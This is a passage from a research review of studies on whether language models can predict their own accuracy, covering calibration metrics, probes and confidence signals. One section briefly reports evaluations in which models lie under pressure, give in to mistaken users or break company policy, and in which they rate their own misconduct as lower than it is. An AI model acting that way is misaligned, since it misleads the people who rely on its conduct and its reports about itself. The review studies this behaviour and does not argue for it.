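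This kind of knowledge did not carry over well to a new domain. Xiao and colleagues trained the general predictor only on MMLU, then applied it to trivia questions. It separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a predictor trained on trivia did, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5 percent of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031.

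### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting tested models without any extra training. Between February and April 2026, they collected judgements from 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions came from six benchmarks:

- SQuAD (general knowledge)
- MMLU-Pro (academic and professional subjects)
- LegalBench (contracts)
- MATH (competition mathematics)
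- Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics)
- SciCode (scientific programming)

For most of these, the researchers withheld helpful information, such as the Wikipedia passage that normally comes with a SQuAD question or the answer options in MMLU-Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer correctly without that information, and the model wrote a brief explanation followed by yes or no.

The first step was to check whether the models said yes to the same questions. An ordinary correlation is misleading here because some models say yes far more often than others. Suppose model A says yes to 80 of 100 questions and model B to 50, in the following pattern.

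| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| A says no | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The ordinary correlation between the two sets of judgements is only 0.5, but B never outputs yes for a question where A outputs no. The two models could be ranking the questions in exactly the same order, with B using a stricter threshold for yes.

*Tetrachoric correlation* corrects for such differences in threshold. It assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed estimate of how easy a question is, and that it says yes when this estimate is above the model's own threshold. The share of yes answers fixes the threshold. In the example, it is 0.84 standard deviations below the average for A and exactly at the average for B. The tetrachoric correlation is the value of $\rho$ at which the hidden estimates $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, with thresholds $h_A$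 and $h_B$, reproduce how often both models say yes:

$$P(Z_A>h_A,\; Z_B>h_B;\; \rho)=\text{share of questions to which both say yes}.$$

If the hidden estimates were unrelated, both models would say yes to 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent of the questions. If the estimates were identical, this share would be 50 percent, the highest possible with these thresholds. The table has 50 percent, so the tetrachoric correlation is 1.

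Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models, then used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying scales that could explain all the correlations. If the 20 models' estimates of difficulty were unrelated, each scale would account for about 5 percent of the variation, apart from noise, but the actual figures were much higher.

| Benchmark | Share of first factor | Share of second factor |
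|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| LegalBench | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| SciCode | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.12 |

On the factual benchmarks, Moran and Whiting conclude that models mostly share one scale of difficulty and differ in where they set the threshold. MMLU-Pro fits this description best. SQuAD has the largest first factor, but its second is also large, and on LegalBench the two are nearly equal. They think the second factor is partly an artifact, because models that answer yes to almost everything or almost nothing produce very noisy correlations. This is plausible, but the LegalBench figures support a single scale less clearly than their conclusion implies.

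The method fails on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. Some of the estimated correlations there are inconsistent with each other, which real correlations cannot be. This suggests that the method wrongly assumes the estimates are normally distributed. Moran and Whiting treat those factor results as exploratory.

### Whether the shared scale is the right one

A shared sense of difficulty could be accurate. If all models fail on the same questions, models with excellent self-knowledge would all predict failure on those questions. The models' results do have a strong common factor, which accounts for about 68 percent of the variation on SQuAD.

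Moran and Whiting scored each question on a common scale of confidence and a common scale of performance. On SQuAD, the two scores correlated at 0.59. When they kept only the questions where 10 to 90 percent of models said yes and 10 to 90 percent answered correctly, the correlation fell to 0.23. It also fell from 0.38 to 0.19 on MMLU-Pro and from 0.43 to 0.08 on Omni-MATH, while on LegalBench it was close to zero from the start. Some of the fall was to be expected, because removing the easiest and hardest questions lowers almost any correlation of this kind. Still, models seem able to identify questions that are trivial or hopeless for language models, but much less able to judge the difficulty of those in between.

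Even this limited shared knowledge usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgement did. For a typical model on each benchmark, the researchers asked the question 20 times with random sampling and used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence. They compared this with the average of all the models' single judgements, which was the better predictor in six of seven cases. On SQuAD, for example, Claude 3 Haiku's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.750 for the average. This doesn't prove that Claude 3 Haiku has no knowledge of itself, since averaging many models cancels out errors that one model repeats each time.

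The models' explanations sometimes contained more information than their final yes or no. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features of the question and the explanation, such as length and the number of hedging words. On LegalBench, it predicted Gemini 2.0 Flash's successes with an AUROC of 0.788, while the model's own judgement was no better than chance at 0.474. The classifier matched or beat the model's own judgement on three of the six benchmarks. However, it had learned from a record of right and wrong answers, which gave it an advantage, and on LegalBench the question features alone achieved an AUROC of 0.662.

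### When two models disagree

If models can assess their own abilities, this should show on questions where their predictions about themselves differ. Suppose model A predicts that it can answer a question and model B predicts that it can't. If A then gets the question right and B gets it wrong, that is evidence for self-knowledge, and the reverse result is evidence against it.

*Pairwise calibration* applies this idea to all the questions in a benchmark. For each question, Moran and Whiting take the difference between the two models' confidence (1, 0 or −1) and the difference between their results (also 1, 0 or −1). They then correlate the two differences across questions using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that adjusts for ties. A value of 0 means that the differences in confidence don't help predict which model will do better.

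The averages over all pairs were 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. These values are above chance but tiny.

The reason they are so small becomes clearer when tau is replaced by a covariance, which behaves similarly here. Let $c$ stand for confidence and $p$ for performance. Then

$$\mathrm{cov}(c_A-c_B,\;p_A-p_B)=\mathrm{cov}(c_A,p_A)+\mathrm{cov}(c_B,p_B)-\mathrm{cov}(c_A,p_B)-\mathrm{cov}(c_B,p_A).$$

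The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence fits its own results, and the last two measure how well it fits the other model's results. Apart from a factor of two, the result is the self-advantage from the invented example. It can be small because confidence doesn't predict either model's results, or because it predicts both models' results equally well.

To tell these apart, Moran and Whiting estimated what tau would be without the last two terms. They shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgement with its result. Each model's calibration stayed the same, but its judgements no longer lined up with the other model's results. On every benchmark except MATH, tau was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data. The judgements did contain information about the models' own results, but almost as much about other models' results.

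The small remainder could also come from a gap in accuracy between the two models. Suppose B fails nearly every question and answers no nearly every time. The questions where A beats B are then the questions that A can answer. A general estimate of difficulty is enough to identify those, so the pair will have a positive tau even if neither model's answers reflect anything specific to that model. If this explains the remainder, it should disappear between models of similar accuracy. Moran and Whiting found that it did on every benchmark except MATH.

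This control leaves fewer pairs to compare as the permitted gap in accuracy gets smaller. Models with similar accuracy may also resemble each other in other ways, which would leave fewer differences that self-knowledge could reveal. So the result rules out a large amount of model-specific knowledge in these judgements, but a small amount could have gone undetected.

### The exception in mathematics

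On MATH, tau stayed about the same even between models of equal accuracy. Moran and Whiting sorted the pairs by type of training and found that the effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained for extended reasoning. The median tau in those pairs was 0.129. It was not statistically significant in pairs of two reasoning models or two non-reasoning models.

The explanations showed why. Instead of judging whether they could solve the problem, the reasoning models often started solving it and then said yes or no based on how it went. The researchers counted an explanation as an attempt if it had at least three of five features:

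- phrases such as "therefore" that lead to a solution
- mathematical notation
- words for computation, such as "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

They had no independent labels to check this rule against, so they validated it by reading samples. They report, however, that the difference between the two types of model was not subtle.

Moran and Whiting set the result aside because they define metacognition as assessing an ability without exercising it. This definition is too strict for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model can solve a particular problem has no reason to object if the model tries it first. But the exclusion makes sense for domain reports, because a model asked how good it is at mathematics has no particular problem to try.

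The study may also have missed finer differences between models that both said yes, because each model gave a single yes or no per question at a temperature of zero (with randomness switched off).

More importantly for domain strengths, Moran and Whiting calculated every tau within a single benchmark, so a model that said yes more often on exactly the benchmarks where it outperforms others would not get a higher tau for doing so. They do have some evidence that models don't behave this way. Models that said yes unusually often on the general-knowledge questions also tended to do so on the mathematics problems, with a typical correlation of about 0.5 between conditions, and a model's average confidence on a benchmark predicted its accuracy there poorly. A model's share of yes answers therefore seems to depend partly on a general tendency to say yes. But the study doesn't directly test whether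 a model can tell its stronger subjects from its weaker ones.

### Predicting accuracy by subject

Blandfort and Pawar tested this as part of a larger study of what models can predict about their own behavior. Eight of their nine evaluations concern conduct, such as lying under pressure, giving in to a user who is wrong, or breaking company policy. The ninth, called Capability, measures accuracy in 57 MMLU subjects, with 20 questions in each. The researchers used 34 subjects to choose the wording of their prompts and kept the other 23 for the final test.

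The study has 12 model entries but only nine models. Six are small or medium-sized. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each appear twice, once with reasoning off and once with it set to low.

For each subject, the researchers obtained predictions in several ways and correlated them with the model's measured accuracy. The table shows the average correlations for Capability.

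| Information used | Whom the question is about | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the subject | The model itself | 0.06 |
| Description of the subject | AI agents in general | 0.10 |
| Descriptions of two subjects, choosing between them | The model itself | 0.29 |
| The model's accuracy in other subjects | The model itself | 0.10 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | The named model | 0.19 |
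| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.43 |
| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| The exact test questions, averaged over other models | Each of those models itself | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy | No question asked | 0.83 |

The first row is a domain report as defined here, and it was almost unrelated to the truth. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked no worse. The difference between 0.06 and 0.10 is not meaningful, because with 23 subjects a single model's correlation has a standard error of about 0.2. Averaging over models reduces this error only partly, since all the models are tested on the same subjects.

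Asking the model to choose between two subjects worked better, at 0.29. This may be a better way to ask about strengths, since the model only has to compare subjects and can't give the same percentage for all of them. However, Blandfort and Pawar did not ask this question about AI agents in general, so the 0.29 could come entirely from knowledge of which subjects are hard for any model.

The correlations rose a good deal when a model saw the exact questions and estimated the chance of success on each one. The researchers averaged these estimates by subject, so the model did not rate the subjects directly. Again, the correlation was nearly the same whether the model was asked about itself (0.43) or about AI agents in general (0.40).

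The figure of 0.62 for other models makes self-knowledge look worse than it is, because it uses an average of many models, which contains less noise than the result for one model. A fairer comparison matches one model's predictions with one model's results. Here, predictions made with the exact questions correlated at 0.43 with the predictor's own accuracy and at 0.40 with the accuracy of other models, so any self-advantage is very small.

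### Asking models about each other by name

In the experiment closest to the test for self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models about all six by name, giving it only the description of each subject. The table below uses the correlations they published for the 34 subjects in the first group. The last two columns and the bottom row are averages calculated from those correlations.

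| Model | Predicting itself | Predicting the other five | Predicted by the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On average, the models predicted themselves no better than they predicted each other. Every other model described Llama 3.3's strengths better than Llama 3.3 did. Llama 4 Maverick is the best candidate for self-knowledge because it predicted itself better than it predicted the others and better than they predicted it. But differences of this size in one of six models could easily be due to chance.

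When the same six models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves correlated with the truth at 0.41, compared with 0.21 for their predictions about other named models. But a model's predictions about another model fitted its own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21), so most of the advantage did not come from self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar think that when a model reads a question, this triggers some of the same processing as answering it, which influences its predictions about any model. They accept that this is a kind of privileged information, though the models weren't using it to describe themselves in particular. The advantage also nearly vanished in the 23 subjects kept for the final test.

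Asking models about themselves rather than about AI agents in general made their answers more flattering but no better at distinguishing strong subjects from weak ones. On the conduct evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate of bad behavior 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. On Capability, when they had only a description of the subject, they rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general. Both Capability ratings were still below the measured accuracy, by 8 points for themselves and 15 for AI agents in general.

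### How much there was to know

Blandfort and Pawar caution that the model-specific share on Capability is only about 0.04 by their estimate, which means other models' results explain about 96 percent of the reliably predictable variation. With a correlation of 0.83, this implies a noise ceiling of about 0.85. Even perfect self-knowledge could therefore hardly have improved on knowledge of what models in general find hard, so the lack of a self-advantage on Capability is weak evidence against self-knowledge.

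The estimate depends on which models are compared and how well the researchers estimated the noise. They use it to rank the evaluations rather than as an exact measure, and describe it as an upper limit on what a model could report about itself.

But the small share is also a problem for the view that models report what is hard for models in general. A model could have reached a correlation of 0.83 on Capability by describing the average results of other models, but the domain reports reached only 0.06. So the models either lacked accurate knowledge of which subjects are generally hard or didn't use it when asked about a subject in the abstract. The smaller models' reports agreed more with each other (0.38) than with the accuracy of the model that made them (0.12). These models seem to share an idea of what is hard for AI that only loosely matches what is actually hard.

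When models could see the questions, their judgements did reflect shared difficulty to a useful degree. The view therefore fits judgements about particular questions much better than it fits domain reports. In Yin and colleagues' figures for MMLU-Pro categories, eight strong models averaged a correlation of about 0.2. That result is somewhat more favorable to the domain reports but still leaves most of the shared pattern unexplained.

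Some of the conduct evaluations give models more opportunity to show self-knowledge. In one, the model acts as an airline's customer service agent while a user pushes it to break the rules. Models differ greatly in which rules they break, with a model-specific share of about 0.97, but the correlation between self-reports and actual behavior was only 0.01. This evaluation is a better test of whether models know anything specific about themselves, though it is less informative about domain strengths. It covers only seven situations, and training may lead models to deny that they would break rules.

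Across all nine evaluations, self-reports added nothing detectable to what other models' behavior already predicted. When models were given the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with their actual behavior (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20) after Blandfort and Pawar controlled for other models' behavior. This correlation came mainly from the evaluations of demographic bias and of giving in to users. It might reflect self-knowledge, or just information in the questions that the other models' results don't capture.

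The frontier models were not clearly better at describing themselves than the smaller ones. In the four evaluations that allow a comparison, their self-reports had an average advantage of 0.02 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17). Across all 12 entries, those with higher MMLU accuracy tended to give better self-reports (correlation 0.48). This could be chance with so few entries, but it is also possible that self-reports improve as models become more capable.

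### Training models on their own behavior

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to give models the knowledge they seemed to lack by fine-tuning four models on records of their own behavior. The records covered a tendency that varies between models, which is how much more readily a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering "yes" rather than "no". On new categories of behavior, the correlation between predicted and actual tendencies rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

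However, the training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. Llama 3.3's behavior changed the most, and its reports after training partly described how it had behaved before. Further rounds of training would have the same problem, because each would change the behavior again.

The improvement did not extend to domain strengths. Blandfort and Pawar report results for seven of the fine-tuned versions, and six of them described their accuracy by MMLU subject less well than before. This counts against the idea that models have a general capacity for self-description that some practice would bring out. It doesn't show that training on a record of accuracy would fail, because none of the training concerned accuracy.

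A second type of training had an equally narrow effect. The researchers taught models to predict features of their next reply to a given prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3's accuracy at this rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behavior rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model has different information available when it predicts a single reply than when it estimates a rate across many situations, such as its accuracy in law. When it predicts a reply, it has the prompt, and its internal activity may already contain the beginnings of that reply. A rate depends on how the model would behave in all the situations, and may not be present anywhere in its activity while it answers a question about itself. If so, training could only teach it facts about the kinds of situation covered in the training data.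 Blandfort and Pawar offer this as a hypothesis and propose several ways to test it. The most direct is to look for a model's own rates in its internal activity. They did not do this, and their results can't show whether the information is missing or the model holds it but doesn't put it into words.

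## The case that models hold more than they say

One view is that a model that describes its strengths badly often has information about them but fails to put it into words. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". If they are right, a poor report is only weak evidence of poor self-knowledge.

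The claim that models hold more than they say requires a model's implicit signals to predict correctness better than its words do. A mismatch between the two is not enough. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term *faithful calibration* for agreement between a model's expressed and intrinsic confidence, whether or not either matches its accuracy. Suppose a model puts a probability of 0.60 on each of its answers, states 90 percent confidence, and is right 90 percent of the time. Its words are unfaithful to its token probabilities, but they are the better guide to its accuracy.

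### How a probe works

At every layer of its network, a language model turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. To train it, researchers put thousands of questions to the model, record the activations at the end of each question, and mark the model's answers. They then choose the weights that best separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong, and test the probe on new questions. An AUROC well above 0.5 means that the activations contain information about correctness before the model has written any of its answer.

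However, the activations also encode the question. If a model usually fails on questions about boxers of the 1950s, a probe can learn to recognize those questions and predict failure, even if the model has not assessed anything.

### Probes on a model's own activations and on another's

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's activations hold information about its correctness that other models' activations lack. They trained probes on the activations of different models reading the same questions. For example, one probe predicted Llama's correctness from Llama's activations and another predicted it from Gemma's, both trained on the same record of Llama's right and wrong answers. The *premium gap* is the AUROC of the probe on the model's own activations minus that of the best probe on another model's.

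The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. A fourth model, which only converts text into numerical representations, served as an outside source. Three of the datasets test factual knowledge (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Mintaka), and two test mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). HotpotQA normally comes with documents, but the researchers left these out so that the models had to rely on memory.

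On the full test sets, a model's own activations predicted its correctness hardly any better than another model's activations did. On factual questions, only Gemma's own activations had an advantage. They were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so Gemma seems to represent questions in a generally more informative way. In mathematics, no model had an advantage. This agrees with the earlier finding by Xiao and colleagues that models predict each other's correctness about as well as their own.

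Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding an advantage. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose two models answer 100 questions with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
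| A wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A probe that read B's chances of success perfectly from B's activations, using nothing specific to A, would still correctly predict A's result on 80 of the 100 questions. Its AUROC for A would be 0.79. A might have equally good private information about itself, but on the full set B's would be nearly as useful for predicting A's results.

The researchers therefore looked only at the *disagreement subset*, the questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. In the example, these are the 20 questions that the probe tracking B always gets wrong. They kept the probes trained on all the questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict the opposite of the other model's result.

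On these questions, a statistically significant premium gap appeared in all nine combinations of a model and a factual dataset. No gap appeared in mathematics. Probes that could combine activations in more complicated ways gave the same pattern. The table shows the premium gap averaged over layers in a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a model to predict and as an outside source.

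| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | Mintaka, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
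| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

With the larger model included, some of the gaps on Mintaka were no longer significant, but those on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were.

### How large the advantage is

Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual advantage as about 5 percent, meaning that the model's own probe closes about 5 percent of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The gain in AUROC is therefore smaller than 0.05. If the best outside probe has an AUROC of 0.50, for example, the model's own probe has about 0.525. In the follow-up, the gaps at the best layer were larger, up to 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA.

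The published percentages also imply approximate AUROCs behind the gaps. On all questions, the probes on a model's own activations mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.8 in the factual datasets. On the disagreements, they scored about 0.48 to 0.57 when averaged over layers and about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layer. Most of what these probes detect is therefore difficulty that the models share. When shared difficulty doesn't help, the probes can barely tell which of two models will be right.

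Part of the gap also arises because the outside probes do badly. For Llama on TriviaQA, the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for its own probe and slightly less for the best outside one. As in the invented example, an outside probe that has learned to track the other model's chances of success will predict wrongly on exactly these questions. The gap still requires one of the two models to have some information specific to itself, since probes that detected only shared features of the questions would all do equally well. The result is good evidence that such information exists but is limited.

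Memory would explain why the premium gap appears in factual tasks. Whether a model can recall who won a particular award depends on what it retained from training, which differs between models. The gap was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which is consistent with the signal building up as the model retrieves a fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can read. The evidence on GSM1K is weak, though, because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of its questions. On MATH, they disagreed on more than 2,500, so a gap as large as those in the factual tasks would probably have been visible.

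In another experiment, the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained new probes on the resulting activations. In the factual datasets, these probes kept between 54 and 75 percent of the original probes' advantage over chance, so much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the people and things in the question. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (2026) reports a related limit, that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, regardless of whether the result is true. The activations looked distinctive when a model made something up without any stored knowledge behind it, but when it followed a false association, they looked much like those behind a correct answer.

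For judging domain strengths, a model's privileged information about itself may matter less than information outsiders can also get. Ashuach and colleagues compared questions within one dataset, so their result concerns which particular facts a model can recall. An outsider with a model's record by subject can see that it is better at history than at law. The model would need privileged information to match that outsider only if it did not have the record.

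The experiment also used a probe to extract the information. Researchers chose the probe's weights using thousands of marked answers that the model never received, and the experiment doesn't show that the model can use the same combination of activations when asked about its confidence. Similarly, a doctor can measure the blood pressure inside a patient's body, but the patient usually can't feel it. Privileged access, as defined earlier, requires that the model itself can use the information, and Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

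### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar studied how the information in a model's activations relates to the confidence it states. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of prompt. One asked only for an answer, one only for the model's confidence that it could solve the problem, and one for both.

The researchers trained a probe on activations under the answer-only prompt to predict how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured success rate when they grouped the questions by that rate. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated under the confidence-only prompt. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0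 if they are at right angles. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so the pattern that predicted the model's accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that predicted its stated confidence.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and two probes can extract related information using different weights. Miao and Ungar therefore repeated the comparison with ten directions for each quantity. When they removed all ten accuracy directions from the activations, the probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99 percent of its explanatory power. When they removed the confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96 percent. The two kinds of information are largely separate but clearly overlap at some layers.

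The relationship also depended on the prompt. Miao and Ungar defined each direction here as the difference between the average activations of high and low cases. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions rose to 0.26. When it had to give a rating and solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, so activity associated with high stated confidence was associated with low accuracy. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suspect that the model mistakes effort for competence. But their published prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, so reasoning the model had already written can't be the cause, and having to solve the problem next seems to be enough to produce the effect.

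They then added the confidence direction to the model's activations while it was replying, which raised the confidence it stated. Subtracting the direction lowered it. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, average stated confidence ranged from 18 to 86 percent depending on the strength of the intervention. Unlike the probe for accuracy, this direction demonstrably affects what the model writes.

Finally, they used the accuracy probe to set the intervention strength for each question, so that the model would state roughly the confidence the probe predicted. On MATH, expected calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

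Much of this improvement may come from correcting the overall level of stated confidence rather than from recovering hidden knowledge. If Qwen's stated confidence was too high by 36 points on average, subtracting 36 from every figure would have reduced its mean squared error from 0.167 to about 0.037, close to the 0.035 that the intervention achieved. For Llama, the same calculation gives 0.062, compared with 0.024 for the intervention, so the probe did add information that Llama's stated confidence did not contain. In both cases, the intervention made the model state information that came from a probe trained on the model's results. This does not show that the model could have found the information unaided.

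Miao and Ungar acknowledge that models of this size may not represent larger ones. The link between activations and words can also change with training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training strengthened it in Llama-3-8B.

### Words and token probabilities

Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities is simpler, because it doesn't require training a probe. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured both on the same questions, using five prompt designs. Their main analysis of confidence covers five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, where these models got 16 to 29 percent of questions right, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal did not change the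 direction of the result for any model.

Overconfidence of this kind can hide differences between tasks. Llama-3.2-3B was about 75 percent accurate on the science questions of ARC-Challenge and 23 percent accurate on MMLU-Pro, a gap of 52 points. Its stated confidence on MMLU-Pro was at least 83 percent, so its stated confidence on ARC-Challenge could have been at most 17 points higher.

On the four easier benchmarks, however, neither signal was consistently better calibrated. A smaller calibration error on MMLU-Pro also doesn't show that token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

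Kumaran and colleagues did measure this separation, on 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The AUROC of token probabilities was higher than that of stated confidence for every model:

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 |

Of these comparisons, this one supports the position most clearly, because no adjustment of the stated numbers that preserves their order could close the gap. Calibration was easier to fix. A correction found using a separate set of questions reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from between 0.16 and 0.27 to 0.032 or less. Before any correction, token probabilities were worse calibrated than stated confidence for three of the four models.

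Kumaran and colleagues also trained probes on Gemma's activations just before its answer. The probes predicted both its stated confidence and its token probabilities. Once the activations were known, neither signal helped much to predict the other, which is why the researchers call both signals lossy. But a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below that of the token probabilities. The activations contained more information than either signal alone about how confident the model would appear, but not much more about whether it was right.

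### When stated confidence does better

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with a different implicit signal. They gave 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which each wrote a short answer and a confidence in the same reply. They then had each model answer every question three more times and counted how many of those answers matched the original. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement.

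Agreement did badly because the models repeated their mistakes. For four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight, all three additional answers matched the original. These errors therefore got the maximum score, and no correct answer could rank above them. Even if every correct DeepSeek answer had also got the maximum, the AUROC would have been only 0.78, close to the measured 0.765. More repetitions might separate some of the ties, but they wouldn't help with an error the model repeats every time.

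With so few errors, the exact figures are unreliable. A single error accounts for about a ninth of the pairs used to compute DeepSeek's AUROC, so changing the confidence on one wrong answer could shift the result by as much as 0.11. The study also didn't measure token probabilities or activations. It shows that stated confidence can be very informative and beat one implicit signal, but a probe might have done better.

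Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that automatic scoring had marked several correct answers as wrong, for example because the model gave a fuller name than the answer key. When the model had been highly confident in these answers, the scoring mistakes made it look overconfident. Correcting them raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet, and made both models appear considerably better calibrated.

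### Why the winner changes

| Study | Task | Measure | Stated confidence | Implicit signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Factual questions, four options | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.53–0.60 | Token probabilities: 0.63–0.75 |
| Meyer and colleagues | TriviaQA, free answers | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.94–0.96 | Agreement: 0.77–0.79 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee | MMLU-Pro, ten options | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.61–0.78 | Token probabilities: 0.09–0.50 |
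| Miao and Ungar | MATH, worked solutions | Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.15–0.36 | Token probabilities: 0.68–0.75 |

These studies differ in several respects, so the table can't show which difference matters most. Task format probably explains a good deal. On MATH, the model writes out a solution before its final answer. That solution largely determines the answer, so the model is likely to give the answer a high probability even if the solution contains a mistake. Token probabilities are more informative when the model has to choose an option immediately.

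Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any signal can predict correctness, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows half the answers and guesses the rest among four options. It will get 62.5 percent right, and a fifth of its correct answers will be guesses. A signal that perfectly separated knowledge from guessing would have an AUROC of only 0.90. Lucky guesses are much rarer with free answers, which would tend to raise AUROC for both kinds of signal.

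Newer models may be better at stating their confidence. Meyer and colleagues tested much more recent models than GPT-4o, and the models in the other two studies were small. Size alone is not enough, though, since DeepSeek 671B's stated confidence had an AUROC of just 0.559 in Kumaran and colleagues' study.

The wording of the request also matters. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent wordings to ask about the same fixed answers, confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4 to 9 percent of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's data, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in fewer than 5 percent of its replies on three of the five benchmarks under one prompt, but it usually complied under other prompts. A test with only that one prompt would have suggested that the model had almost nothing to report.

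Implicit signals depend on similar choices by the researchers. A model may put some of its probability on words that aren't permitted answers, so researchers can either use the raw probability of the chosen option or divide it by the total probability of all permitted options. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, the same model on the same questions had an error of 0.891 with one method and 0.066 with the other.

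## Whether bets reveal more than words

A bet is a choice the model makes itself, unlike token probabilities and activations, which researchers read from outside the model. If the model stakes more on the answers that turn out to be right, it must have used some information about their correctness. Bets could therefore reveal differences in strength between domains that the model doesn't state. For example, a model might claim to be equally good at history and mathematics but stake twice as much on its history answers.

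A language model places a bet the same way it states its confidence, by writing a number, and it has no money to lose. A stake of 8 out of 10 may therefore give no more information than a confidence rating of 8 out of 10.

### Wagers in experiments with people

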